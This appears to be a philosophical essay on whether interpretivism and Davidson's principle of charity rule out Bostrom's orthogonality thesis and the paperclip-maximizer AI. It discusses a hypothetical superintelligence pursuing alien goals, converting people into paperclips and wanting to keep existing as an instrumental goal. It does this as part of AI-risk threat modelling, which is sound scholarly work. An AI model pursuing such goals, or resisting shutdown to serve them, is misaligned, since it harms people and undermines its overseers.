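# Whether Recognizing an AI as an Agent Requires It to Share Human Values

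## The question and the argument behind it

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, the standard example of an agent whose goals no human shares is a highly capable AI that wants only paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists it alongside an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one that wants only to calculate decimal places of pi. In the usual telling, the paperclip AI plans far better than any person and eventually turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It does this because it wants paperclips for their own sake, not necessarily out of cruelty.

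Some views in the philosophy of mind seem to rule out the paperclip AI in this example. On these views, a system has beliefs and goals only if someone could correctly interpret it as having them, and interpretation works only where the interpreter and the system largely agree about what is true and what is worth wanting. An agent, in this discussion, is a system to which one can correctly attribute beliefs and goals that explain its behaviour. If these views are right, a machine might fill the world with paperclips, but it could not be an agent that wants paperclips and nothing else. The question is whether this conclusion really follows and, if it does, whether it gives anyone a reason to worry less about the machine.

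### Interpretivism

Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds it in the work of two American philosophers, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and makes it precise with an imaginary figure, the Ideal Interpreter. She is an idealized human being who knows all the relevant facts about a subject's movements and surroundings and makes no mistakes. Her starting information can't include the subject's beliefs and desires, since that would make the view trivial. Byrne formulates the view for belief as a biconditional: a subject believes a proposition if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. A matching biconditional covers desire. Interpretivists take both to be a priori, that is, knowable by reflection on what belief and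 desire are.

Interpretivists deny the ordinary assumption that somebody could have a desire so well hidden that no observer, however good, would ever find it. Byrne compares interpretivism to a view about morality on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealized impartial observer would judge it good, so that no moral fact could be undiscoverable.

Byrne denies that the biconditional explains what *constitutes* a belief. The Ideal Interpreter has beliefs of her own, so the account takes facts about belief for granted on both sides. This does not undermine the argument against the paperclip AI, which depends on only half of the biconditional, namely that nothing has a goal unless an interpretation assigns it that goal.

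Dennett's version starts from prediction. The practical way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as an intelligent opponent that has beliefs about the board and wants to win, since predicting the move from the computer's physics or design is hopeless in practice. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. By 1979, in a passage that Byrne quotes, he was claiming that all it takes for a system to really have beliefs is that its behaviour can be reliably predicted from this stance. Davidson makes a similar claim about speakers, that a fully informed interpreter can learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

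Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They stress that interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, allows very simple creatures to have these attitudes, and that it differs sharply from views that require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. The paperclip AI looks like an easy case by Dennett's formula, since it wants paperclips if treating it as wanting them predicts what it does better than any rival hypothesis. The example is therefore compatible with interpretivism itself. The challenge to it comes from the rules that Davidson says an interpreter has to follow.

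### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a system believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of these. Davidson took the idea from his teacher W. V. Quine, who imagined a field linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the procedure with a speaker who calls out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist notes that he holds this sentence true while a rabbit is in view, and she collects more instances. If he and his neighbours hold the sentence true when and only when a rabbit is visible to them, she provisionally concludes that the sentence *is* true when and only when a rabbit is visible.

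That last inference relies on an unstated assumption. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes, and the linguist knows neither. Someone who took rabbits for ghosts might cry "Ghost!" on exactly the same occasions. To work out the meaning, she has to assume something about the belief, so she assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place.

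In 1974, the American philosopher David Lewis restated the problem in a form that treats desires as no less important than beliefs. The task is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him and nothing else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the same problem now arises for AI systems, with computational facts (a network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs) in place of physical ones. Karl's case was a thought experiment, but the problem is closer to a practical task for AI systems, because researchers can know their computational facts almost completely.

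To solve the problem, an interpreter must assume that the subject is mostly coherent and mostly right. These assumptions are called the principle of charity, which Davidson divides into two parts.

The first part, the principle of coherence, concerns how a subject's attitudes fit together. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, separates a logical and an instrumental side. On the logical side, nobody can think that Harry is a bachelor without also thinking that he is a man and unmarried, because a thought gets its content partly from its relations to other thoughts. On the instrumental side, agents must mostly pursue what they desire in the light of what they believe. If Sheila proposes to Harry, she must have some desire, perhaps to marry him, that connects with a belief about what proposing will lead to. The less coherent an agent's attitudes are, the less determinate it is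 what the agent thinks, and below some level there is nothing to interpret.

The second part, the principle of correspondence, concerns how a subject's attitudes fit the world as the interpreter sees it. She assumes that the subject responds to the same rabbits, rain and people that she would, and so has beliefs that she would consider mostly true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interpreter aims at the most coherent overall interpretation, and she should attribute a mistake to a speaker whose history makes it reasonable. The encyclopedia therefore considers it misleading to describe the principle as maximizing agreement, as people sometimes do.

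The paperclip AI does well on nearly all of this. Its attitudes fit together very well, and its beliefs about steel, factories and human beings are mostly true, since it could not get far otherwise. It fails only if correspondence also covers desires, as Davidson thinks it does, so that an interpreter must take the AI to want mostly what she finds worth wanting. Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, traces this view to Davidson's demand that a theory of interpretation solve for beliefs, meanings and desires together, with charity governing desires as it governs beliefs. On Lillehammer's account, the result is that an interpreter has to regard whoever she is interpreting as generally sharing her desires or values, and that there is a substantial limit on how far two agents' values can coherently conflict. This extension of the principle can be called value charity.

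### The orthogonality thesis

Value charity threatens Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else.

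Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he chose the word to avoid the richer notion of rationality. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong likens the thesis to David Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but applied more narrowly and to thinner concepts. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis,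 though Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive without it.

The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence some chosen goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a wiki about AI alignment, says that at least one agent of the relevant kind exists in the space of possible designs. This leaves open what any particular architecture or way of building agents would produce. (Bostrom also thinks that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim.) To refute the thesis, an objector has to show that the agent in question couldn't exist. It isn't enough to show that most AI systems will turn out decent, or that engineers will avoid the bad designs. Interpretivism is unusual among the possible grounds for an objection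 because it concerns a priori truths about what it is to have a goal, and truths of that kind could show that an agent is impossible.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states a stronger form of the thesis, that an intelligent agent pursuing a given goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose an alien came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a great many paperclips. The example supports the planning half of the thesis, since it shows that means-ends reasoning doesn't depend on which goal it serves. An interpretivist could accept this, though, because the people in the story want the paperclips for the money, and they want the money for ordinary human reasons. The interpretivist doubts that anything could want paperclips for no further reason.

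### The argument in steps

The argument from interpretivism against the orthogonality thesis is a reconstruction. Dennett and Davidson supply its first premise, Davidson its second, and Bostrom its target. Davidson himself died in 2003, nine years before Bostrom's paper, so he can't have aimed it there. Put together, it runs:

1. A system has a goal only if the best interpretation of it assigns that goal. (The interpretation premise.)
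2. No interpretation is acceptable unless it assigns values largely shared with the interpreter. (The shared-value premise.)
3. So no system has radically alien goals.
4. So the orthogonality thesis is false, or holds only within limits.
5. So nobody need fear a system like the paperclip AI.

An alien goal is a final goal that no human holds and that has no appeal to humans on reflection. The word "radically" matters too, because the shared-value premise requires only that values be *largely* shared, which allows one bizarre final goal among many ordinary ones. The paperclip AI has no ordinary final goals, so the premise seems to exclude it.

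On that reading, the two premises do imply that agents can't have radically alien goals, provided two conditions hold. First, the interpreter has to be human, or at least have human-like values. Byrne's interpreter is human by definition, but if a second paperclip AI could serve as interpreter, the two machines would share values perfectly and the premise would rule out nothing. Second, both premises have to be necessarily true. If charity were only sound advice for anthropologists, there could still be agents for whom it fails. Davidson makes the stronger claim about coherence, since he holds that satisfying the norms of rationality is a condition on having thoughts at all. The most contestable part of the argument is whether sharing values is a condition of the same kind.

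The shared-value premise is also ambiguous, because "values" could mean final goals or the means to them. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. The paperclip AI wants to stay in existence so that it can make more paperclips. Most people want to stay in existence too, though not only as a means to something else. If wanting the same means counts as sharing values, the machine may share many of ours, and the denial of radically alien goals no longer rules it out. The argument therefore works only if the premise is about final goals.

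One might also reject the interpretation premise outright. Interpretivism is one theory of what gives mental states their content, and Chalmers lists informational, causal, teleological and inferential theories beside it. On a teleological theory, for instance, what an inner state represents depends largely on what it correlated with in the environment where the organism evolved or learned, not on an interpreter. A defender of such a theory could accept everything Davidson says about how interpreters must proceed and still hold that a machine has goals nobody would assign to it.

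If, however, no system could have radically alien goals, the orthogonality thesis is in trouble. It says that high intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, but a great many final goals would then belong to no possible agent. The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions, and Bostrom already accepts weak constraints. A very dim system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, and a set of motivations may have to connect properly with an agent's decision-making before the agent counts as having them. The interpretivist adds another condition on *having* a goal, but this one excludes far more goals than the others do. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, and the interpretivist would rule out most of the minds outside that cluster.

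Intelligence plays no part in the interpretivist premises, so they exclude a stupid paperclip maximizer as firmly as a brilliant one. Within the range of goals that interpretation permits, any level of intelligence might still go with any goal. "False, or holds only within limits" is therefore the right wording for the fourth step, since whether one calls the orthogonality thesis false or restricted depends on how much one reads into "any final goal".

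A defender of the orthogonality thesis could also reply that the thesis uses "goal" in a generalized sense that does not require a mind. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat plausibly has a goal in this sense, that the temperature be 70 degrees. We can identify that goal without asking whether the thermostat shares our values. If the orthogonality thesis is about goals of this kind, a theory of belief and desire may not apply to it.

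The last step does not follow from the others. Even if nothing could have alien goals, the paperclip AI may still make paperclips out of everything. Concluding that it is harmless because it doesn't want paperclips requires the further premise that a system without a goal could not reliably behave like a system with that goal. Neither interpretivism nor the principle of charity implies this premise, and Bostrom explicitly allows for powerful systems that have nothing clearly like human beliefs and desires.

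### Impossible, indeterminate or unrecognizable

Interpretivist premises can seem to support three different conclusions about the paperclip AI, and they have very different consequences.

The two premises strictly imply that no agent could want only paperclips. The best interpretation of the machine gives it either mostly human values, contrary to the story, or no values at all. "Agent that wants only paperclips" would then be a contradiction, like "married bachelor", and the orthogonality thesis would be wrong that such an agent is possible.

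A milder conclusion is that there may be an agent, but no fact about exactly what it wants. Davidson and Quine both hold that rival interpretations can fit all the evidence equally well. Often this is harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing between two such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, because both describe the same structure. A more worrying indeterminacy would arise if shared values came in degrees, as coherence does, so that an agent's desires became less definite the further its values lay from ours. One interpreter might then take a machine to want paperclips for their own sake, while another might take it to want something familiar and to have strange beliefs about how paperclips bring it about. If nothing settled which interpreter was right, "it wants only paperclips" would be neither true nor false. Byrne shows that interpretivism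 can accommodate this, since an Ideal Interpreter could simply judge that the attitude is indeterminate. On this conclusion, the orthogonality thesis loses its clear example but is not refuted. The conclusion also offers little comfort, because the machine might still behave in a perfectly definite way.

One could also conclude that the agent with alien values exists but that humans could not recognize it as an agent. This claim is about human limits and is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. However, it contradicts Byrne's form of interpretivism, in which the Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human and an agent has only the goals she could find. Anyone who draws this conclusion has therefore dropped the interpretation premise or changed who the interpreter is.

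The British philosopher Timothy Williamson raises this kind of objection to Davidson by imagining superintelligent Martians whose language humans cannot understand, or cannot understand much of. If such a language is possible, tying truth and meaning to what humans can translate seems parochial. In *Untranslatable Languages*, Mantykoski defends Davidson by arguing that Williamson conflates intelligence with rationality, and that the objection fails once the two are distinguished. The defense relies on the coherence half of charity to argue that humans could in principle understand any rational Martians, however intelligent. It doesn't obviously show that humans could understand rational Martians who wanted only paperclips.

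In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden uses Davidson's view of the mind to argue that talk of beliefs and desires would be useless for interpreting "hyperplastic" agents, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of their own structure without ceasing to be agents. The difficulty comes from self-modification, so a hyperplastic agent that began with thoroughly human values would be no easier to interpret. Roden still calls these systems agents, so his sense of the word must include systems that cannot be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires. The argument against the paperclip AI does not allow for this.

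### Objections from what an intelligent system would learn

The interpretivist argument is easy to confuse with some better-known objections to the orthogonality thesis, the main ones of which Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The philosopher Peter Railton proposes that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of the world depends on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, moral sensitivity might come with general intelligence and be hard to remove without damage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument from biology. It argues that knowledge and values co-evolved in living organisms in the service of survival and growth, so the absolute separation that paperclip scenarios assume is highly unrealistic. Dung replies to Railton that the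 orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. Dung adds that Railton's claim is about what systems would acquire by default, which is strictly compatible with a thesis about what is possible. The same is true of the objection that a scenario is unrealistic.

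Olle Häggström, whom Dung also discusses, sets out a different argument. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 41 per cent of metaethicists accept or lean towards the third premise, called moral internalism, and about 45 per cent accept or lean towards its denial. Dung answers that internalism is a conceptual claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely made the judgement, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

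All these objections assume an agent that already has goals, and concern how its intelligence would affect those goals or what else that intelligence would bring. Dung accordingly holds that anyone who wants to undermine the thesis must show that a system could not possess or acquire some of its problem-solving skill unless it had particular final goals. The interpretivist argument, by contrast, would show, if it works, that shared values are necessary for having any goals at all, however good or bad the system is at reaching them.

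## Why an interpreter must assume something about what an agent wants

Charity about beliefs and coherence is probably not enough for an interpreter to work out what an agent wants. Even if she assumes that the agent sees the world much as she does and mostly acts on its desires, too many different sets of desires fit its behaviour, and many of them are absurd. If those two assumptions were enough, she would not need value charity, and the argument against the paperclip AI would fail at its second premise.

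### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

Davidson makes his case for constraining desires in a 1984 lecture, "Expressing Evaluations", now the second essay in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Earlier discussions of radical interpretation, including his own, had focused on how belief and meaning depend on each other. The lecture adds desire as a third unknown. Davidson argues that each of the three depends on the other two, but that desire is in one way the most basic, because someone who knows enough about a person's desires can work out what that person believes, but not the reverse.

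His example is a climber who wants to see into the next valley and can climb either of two mountains. K1 is the easier climb, but the climber may or may not get the view from it. K2 is harder and guarantees the view. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and see nothing, and climbing K2 comes in between. Davidson supposes that the three outcomes are evenly spaced in value, so we can give them utilities of 1, 0 and 0.5. If $p$ is the climber's degree of belief that K1 will give him the view, the expected utility of K1 is

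$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

and the expected utility of K2 is 0.5. He therefore climbs K1 if he thinks success more likely than failure, and K2 if he thinks failure more likely. An interpreter who knows his utilities can run this backwards. She sees him set off up K1 and concludes that he expects to get the view.

Her conclusion depends on the utilities she assumed. If the climber likes hard climbs, so that K2 is worth 0.9 to him, she should infer from the same choice that he thinks success is at least 90 per cent likely. If he doesn't care about the view and wants an easy day, she can infer nothing from his choice about what he expects to see.

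The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how an interpreter can work out an agent's beliefs and desires together, although it might seem that she must know each before she can learn the other. Given enough simple preferences for one option over another, she can recover how strongly the agent believes things and how strongly it wants them, provided that the preferences form a rational pattern. The requirements apply only to the pattern, and Davidson says explicitly that there are "no restrictions on particular preferences". So far as decision theory is concerned, an agent may prefer anything to anything else if its preferences fit this pattern, so a paperclip maximizer would easily meet the requirements.

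Davidson needs more than decision theory provides, because Ramsey's interpreter already knows what the options are and how the agent understands them. A radical interpreter doesn't know this, because she can't yet understand a word the agent says. Davidson therefore gives her more limited evidence, which is that the agent would prefer one sentence to be true rather than another. She can know this without knowing what either sentence means.

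To get from there to beliefs, Davidson uses a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a sentence is roughly the value of learning that it is true. Nobody learns anything from a tautology, so its value is zero, and the values of a sentence and its negation, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to zero. Davidson compares "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Someone might value the truth of each at 1. If he is 99 per cent sure that there will be no war, the value of a war is −99. If he thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of finding a quarter, the value of not finding one is only about −0.01. So if an interpreter notices that he dreads the falsity of one sentence far more than that of the other, she can tell which one he is nearly certain is true.

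This assumes that she can recognize negations and tautologies, but Davidson shows that she can identify these from preferences as well. No coherent agent prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology. This lets her identify the connective "not both", from which she can define "not", "and", "or" and the rest. She then connects words to the world much as Quine's linguist did with "Gavagai!", but she can also use degrees of belief. The agent should give a sentence that means "it is raining" a probability close to 1 in a downpour and a lower one when the rain is hard to see. She learns what the agent believes, wants and means by its sentences all together, at the end of the process.

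So far the interpreter has assumed only that the agent's desires form a rational pattern. In the last few pages of the lecture, Davidson goes further and writes that creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us". He says an interpreter has to match the agent's values to her own, though only in enough matters to make sense of where they differ. His reason is that beliefs and values are about the things that cause them. To identify those things, the interpreter has to look for objects that she and the agent have in common, and assume that these objects cause much the same thoughts and desires in the agent as in her.

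This reasoning is more convincing for beliefs than for desires. If a machine reaches for paperclips whenever it comes across them, the interpreter can tell that its desire concerns paperclips, because she can see them too. She and the machine must have the same objects around them and sort those objects in similar ways, but it is less obvious that she must also find some value in paperclips. Davidson thinks that interpretation requires some shared values as well, though how much sharing he can justify is a separate question. He has a stronger case that the interpreter must assume *something* about desires, because every inference from a choice to a belief relies on such an assumption.

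### One press of a lever

A simpler case than the climber's shows that the same action can fit opposite desires. A machine has two levers, each of which sometimes releases a paperclip, and it presses the left one. It may want paperclips and believe that the left lever releases one with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.1. If a paperclip is worth 1 to it and no paperclip is worth 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. But it may instead want to avoid paperclips and believe that the probabilities are reversed, 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. A paperclip is then worth −1, the expected utilities are −0.1 for left and −0.9 for right, and the machine still presses the left lever.

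Giving the machine more levers doesn't help an interpreter choose between the two explanations. If the first explanation assigns a lever probability $p$ of yielding a paperclip, the second assigns it $1 - p$. The expected utility of pressing that lever is $p$ on the first explanation and $-(1 - p)$, or $p - 1$, on the second. The second value is always 1 less than the first, so the two explanations rank all possible levers in the same order.

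It matters which explanation is right. As Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

Charity about beliefs does settle the lever case if the machine has seen how the levers work. Suppose it has watched each lever a hundred times, and the left one released a paperclip ninety times and the right one ten times. The second explanation now implies that the machine learned the opposite of what it saw. An interpreter who assumes that the machine learns from evidence roughly as she does will reject that explanation, without needing a view on whether paperclips are worth having.

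Charity about beliefs can't rule out another rival explanation, that the machine wants paperclips until 2040 and thumbtacks after that. This explanation attributes the same correct beliefs about the levers to the machine and predicts the same presses today. It is modelled on "grue", an artificial colour that Nelson Goodman introduced in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time, or else blue. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue.

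If a machine wanted paperclips until 2040 and thumbtacks afterwards, an interpreter could find out by waiting until then, or by looking for signs that it was getting ready to make thumbtacks. If she knew what it would do in every possible situation, she might well detect the difference sooner. But suppose the machine wants paperclips everywhere except in regions that it can neither observe nor affect, where it wants thumbtacks. If it became able to affect one of those regions, the exception would stop applying and it would want paperclips there too, so nothing the machine does, or would do, is evidence against this exception.

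### When the agent may be irrational

Both explanations of the lever press assume that the machine chooses well by the standard of its own goals. People often don't, and an interpreter who has to allow for mistakes has one more unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

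Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and contains all of the person's biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the person's policy and environment perfectly. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

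Without further assumptions, an interpreter cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the policy the person actually follows. Every such pair fits everything the person does, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall on some reward function that still fits the person's behaviour.

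Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help an interpreter work out what an agent wants, and may make matters worse. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits has to contain roughly all the information in the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. Some absurd pairs contain hardly anything more, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. In one of them, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do, in each situation, exactly what he does in that situation.

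An interpreter can also take any sensible pair and reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what he seemed to want and is exactly as bad at getting it as he seemed good at getting the original. The reversed pair produces the same policy, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of its description. In the lever example, the reversed pair implies that the machine wants to avoid paperclips, knows that the left lever yields one nine times out of ten, and reliably takes its worst option. Charity about beliefs can't exclude this interpretation, because the machine's beliefs are now correct.

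Davidson's principle of coherence does exclude it, because the machine would always be working against its own desires. But the principle does not exclude an interpretation on which a person wants whatever he does. If he locks himself out of his house, he wanted to be locked out, and if he loses his queen at chess, he wanted to lose it. On this interpretation he is fully coherent and makes no mistakes about the world or in his reasoning, so the only fault is in the desires attributed to him. This is probably the best argument for constraining the content of desires directly.

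The result has limits, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol name. They therefore have to restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They also can't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so they offer this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. For example, a description of a real person's biases would have to include how much the last digits of her social security number affect what she will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them.

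Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

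### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974) had already tried to write down the extra assumptions. *Radical Interpretation* lists six principles for working out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts about him. Most concern Karl's language. The two most relevant here are the Rationalization Principle and the Principle of Charity. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actual behaviour has at least as much expected utility as any alternative. This is roughly what the instrumental side of Davidson's coherence principle requires.

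Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to. In a crude form, the interpreter attributes her own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other principles allow it. Lewis prefers a more careful form, in which a common method of learning should lead to the interpreter's beliefs given her evidence and to Karl's given his, and a common set of "basic intrinsic values" should lead to her desires given her beliefs and to Karl's given his. This holds only approximately, because Karl's upbringing may have changed his basic values as well as his beliefs, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

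This is quite a strong form of value charity, since Karl and his interpreter share some of the things they want for their own sake. It may not count against treating the paperclip AI as an agent, though, because Lewis presents his principles as part of a common-sense theory of *persons*, made up of platitudes that everyone knows. He thinks the theory partly defines belief and desire and partly makes a well-confirmed claim about human beings. The principle that people have much the same basic values could easily belong to the second part. If it does, it's a good guide to Karl but may be little help in interpreting a machine.

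Lewis ends the paper with what he calls a credo. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. Nine years later, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he gives such a proof for interpretations that only have to fit the subject's evidence and behaviour. He represents an interpretation as two numbers for each possible world, one for how probable the subject takes that world to be and one for how good. Worlds are equivalent if the subject would have the same evidence and behave the same way in each. Lewis shows that swapping the numbers of equivalent worlds does not change how well the interpretation fits.

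Suppose two worlds differ only in whether the people on another planet are happy or miserable, and the planet is so far away that the subject can never find out which. A sensible interpretation might give each world a probability of 0.2, with a value of 10 for the happy world and −10 for the miserable one. If we swap the two values, the subject wants these people to be miserable. The total probability of the two worlds is still 0.4 and their average value is still 0, so every prediction about the subject's behaviour stays the same. Because the two probabilities are equal, the swap also leaves the subject's beliefs unchanged, so charity about beliefs gives us no reason to reject the new interpretation.

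Lewis doesn't think looking inside the subject would solve the problem. He argues that even if the interpreter knew the subject's inner states and their causes and effects, she could still give one state the wrong content and compensate by giving the wrong content to others. He admits that his proof uses a simplified model that leaves out much of this information, but he conjectures that perverse interpretations would still be possible in a fuller model.

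Lewis's remedy is to constrain what beliefs and desires can be about. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really resemble one another. Green things are more alike than grue things are. Lewis holds that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it uses more natural properties, which are more "eligible" to be what a thought is about. So an interpreter should take someone to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks, although both desires may fit his behaviour equally well. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that Lewis had come to think philosophy needs a distinction between natural and other properties for many purposes, and that he treated it as more or less primitive.

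Unnatural desires remain possible on this account. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 once any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. Someone could intend to quadd, but he would have to say or think something that makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly. Otherwise, addition "can win by default". Similarly, the machine with the levers wants paperclips if there is no positive evidence for thumbtacks. If someone finds a clock in its program that changes its target in 2040, the odd interpretation may be correct.

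Lewis (1983) makes his account less individualistic in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. He says that Karl has whatever attitudes the best overall scheme for his *kind* assigns to him, even if another interpretation would suit Karl better on his own. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain state of its hardware means that a particular number is in register 17, because the same state has that role in other calculators of the same model. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree about him.

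### Whether the constraint has to be human values

Susan Hurley developed Lewis's idea of eligibility differently in *Natural Reasons* (1989), where she held that the limits on eligible interpretations are themselves evaluative. In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, she writes that these limits "operate at the level of pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something without necessarily settling the matter. When values conflict, Hurley's interpreter assumes only that it is right to describe the conflict in value-laden terms, not that the agent has the right answer. For example, two people who disagree about whether to break a promise in order to help a friend can make sense of each other, because both can see that promises and friends count for something.

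Hurley's constraint threatens the paperclip AI more than naturalness does. Being a paperclip isn't a perfectly natural property, but it's much more natural than being a paperclip before 2040 or a thumbtack afterwards. Naturalness therefore favours interpreting the machine as wanting paperclips, whether or not any human sees the point of wanting them. A strict reader of Hurley might say that this interpretation is ineligible because nothing about a paperclip, apart from its uses, gives even a pro tanto reason to want one. That conclusion requires a view about what could count as a reason for any agent, which the lever problem doesn't supply.

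In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, the philosopher Robbie Williams also questions naturalness. He describes early work in which he concluded that the proposed extra constraints, including Lewis's own, did not succeed. He also worries that naturalness could be an arbitrary addition, like choosing metres over feet to measure a table. He thinks charity is easier to defend, because one can explain that interpretation tells us where people are rational, and so where we can engage with them by giving them reasons. But this defence only supports charity about rationality, because one can give reasons to somebody who wants very different things, provided they are reasons for getting those things. Williams reads Lewis's charity as being about rationality too, not about truth or goodness, although the remarks about basic intrinsic values fit this reading less well than the remarks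 about evidence do.

Lewis did not follow Davidson all the way to objective values. Lillehammer reports that in 1989 Lewis considered a Davidsonian account of how mind and value are related and rejected it as "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

Showing that an interpreter has to assume something about an agent's desires doesn't show that she has to assume they are like her own. For example, under the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, a machine that infers human preferences needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, but it doesn't have to want any of those things itself. Similarly, a vet can work out that a dog wants to chew a bone without wanting the bone herself.

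An interpreter of the machine with the levers seems able to do without human values altogether. Charity about beliefs rules out the interpretation on which the machine has the levers backwards, and coherence rules out the one on which it always picks its worst option. Naturalness counts against the interpretations involving the switch in 2040 and the thumbtacks in unreachable places. It may also count against the interpretation on which the machine wants whatever it happens to do, because the object of that desire is a long list of unrelated movements. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they measure the complexity of the whole pair, while Lewis's constraint applies to what the desire is about. The remaining interpretation is that the machine wants paperclips. Researchers who try to develop formal tests for goals are in effect asking how much an interpreter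 can work out in this way.

People are harder to interpret than the paperclip AI because they want many things at once and often choose badly. When a shopper pays too much for a box of chocolates, we can't use naturalness to determine whether she loves chocolate or was swayed by an irrelevant number. An interpreter would ordinarily rely on a sense, drawn partly from their own case, of how much anyone is likely to care about chocolate. So the argument for shared values looks strongest for confused agents with many desires, and the paperclip AI is neither confused nor torn between desires.

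## How much agreement in values interpretation requires

Davidson holds that any creature with thoughts shares our leading values, but he doesn't list them. He also calls them basic, central and strategically important in two other essays in *Problems of Rationality*, "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), where his examples range from the rules of logic to moral values.

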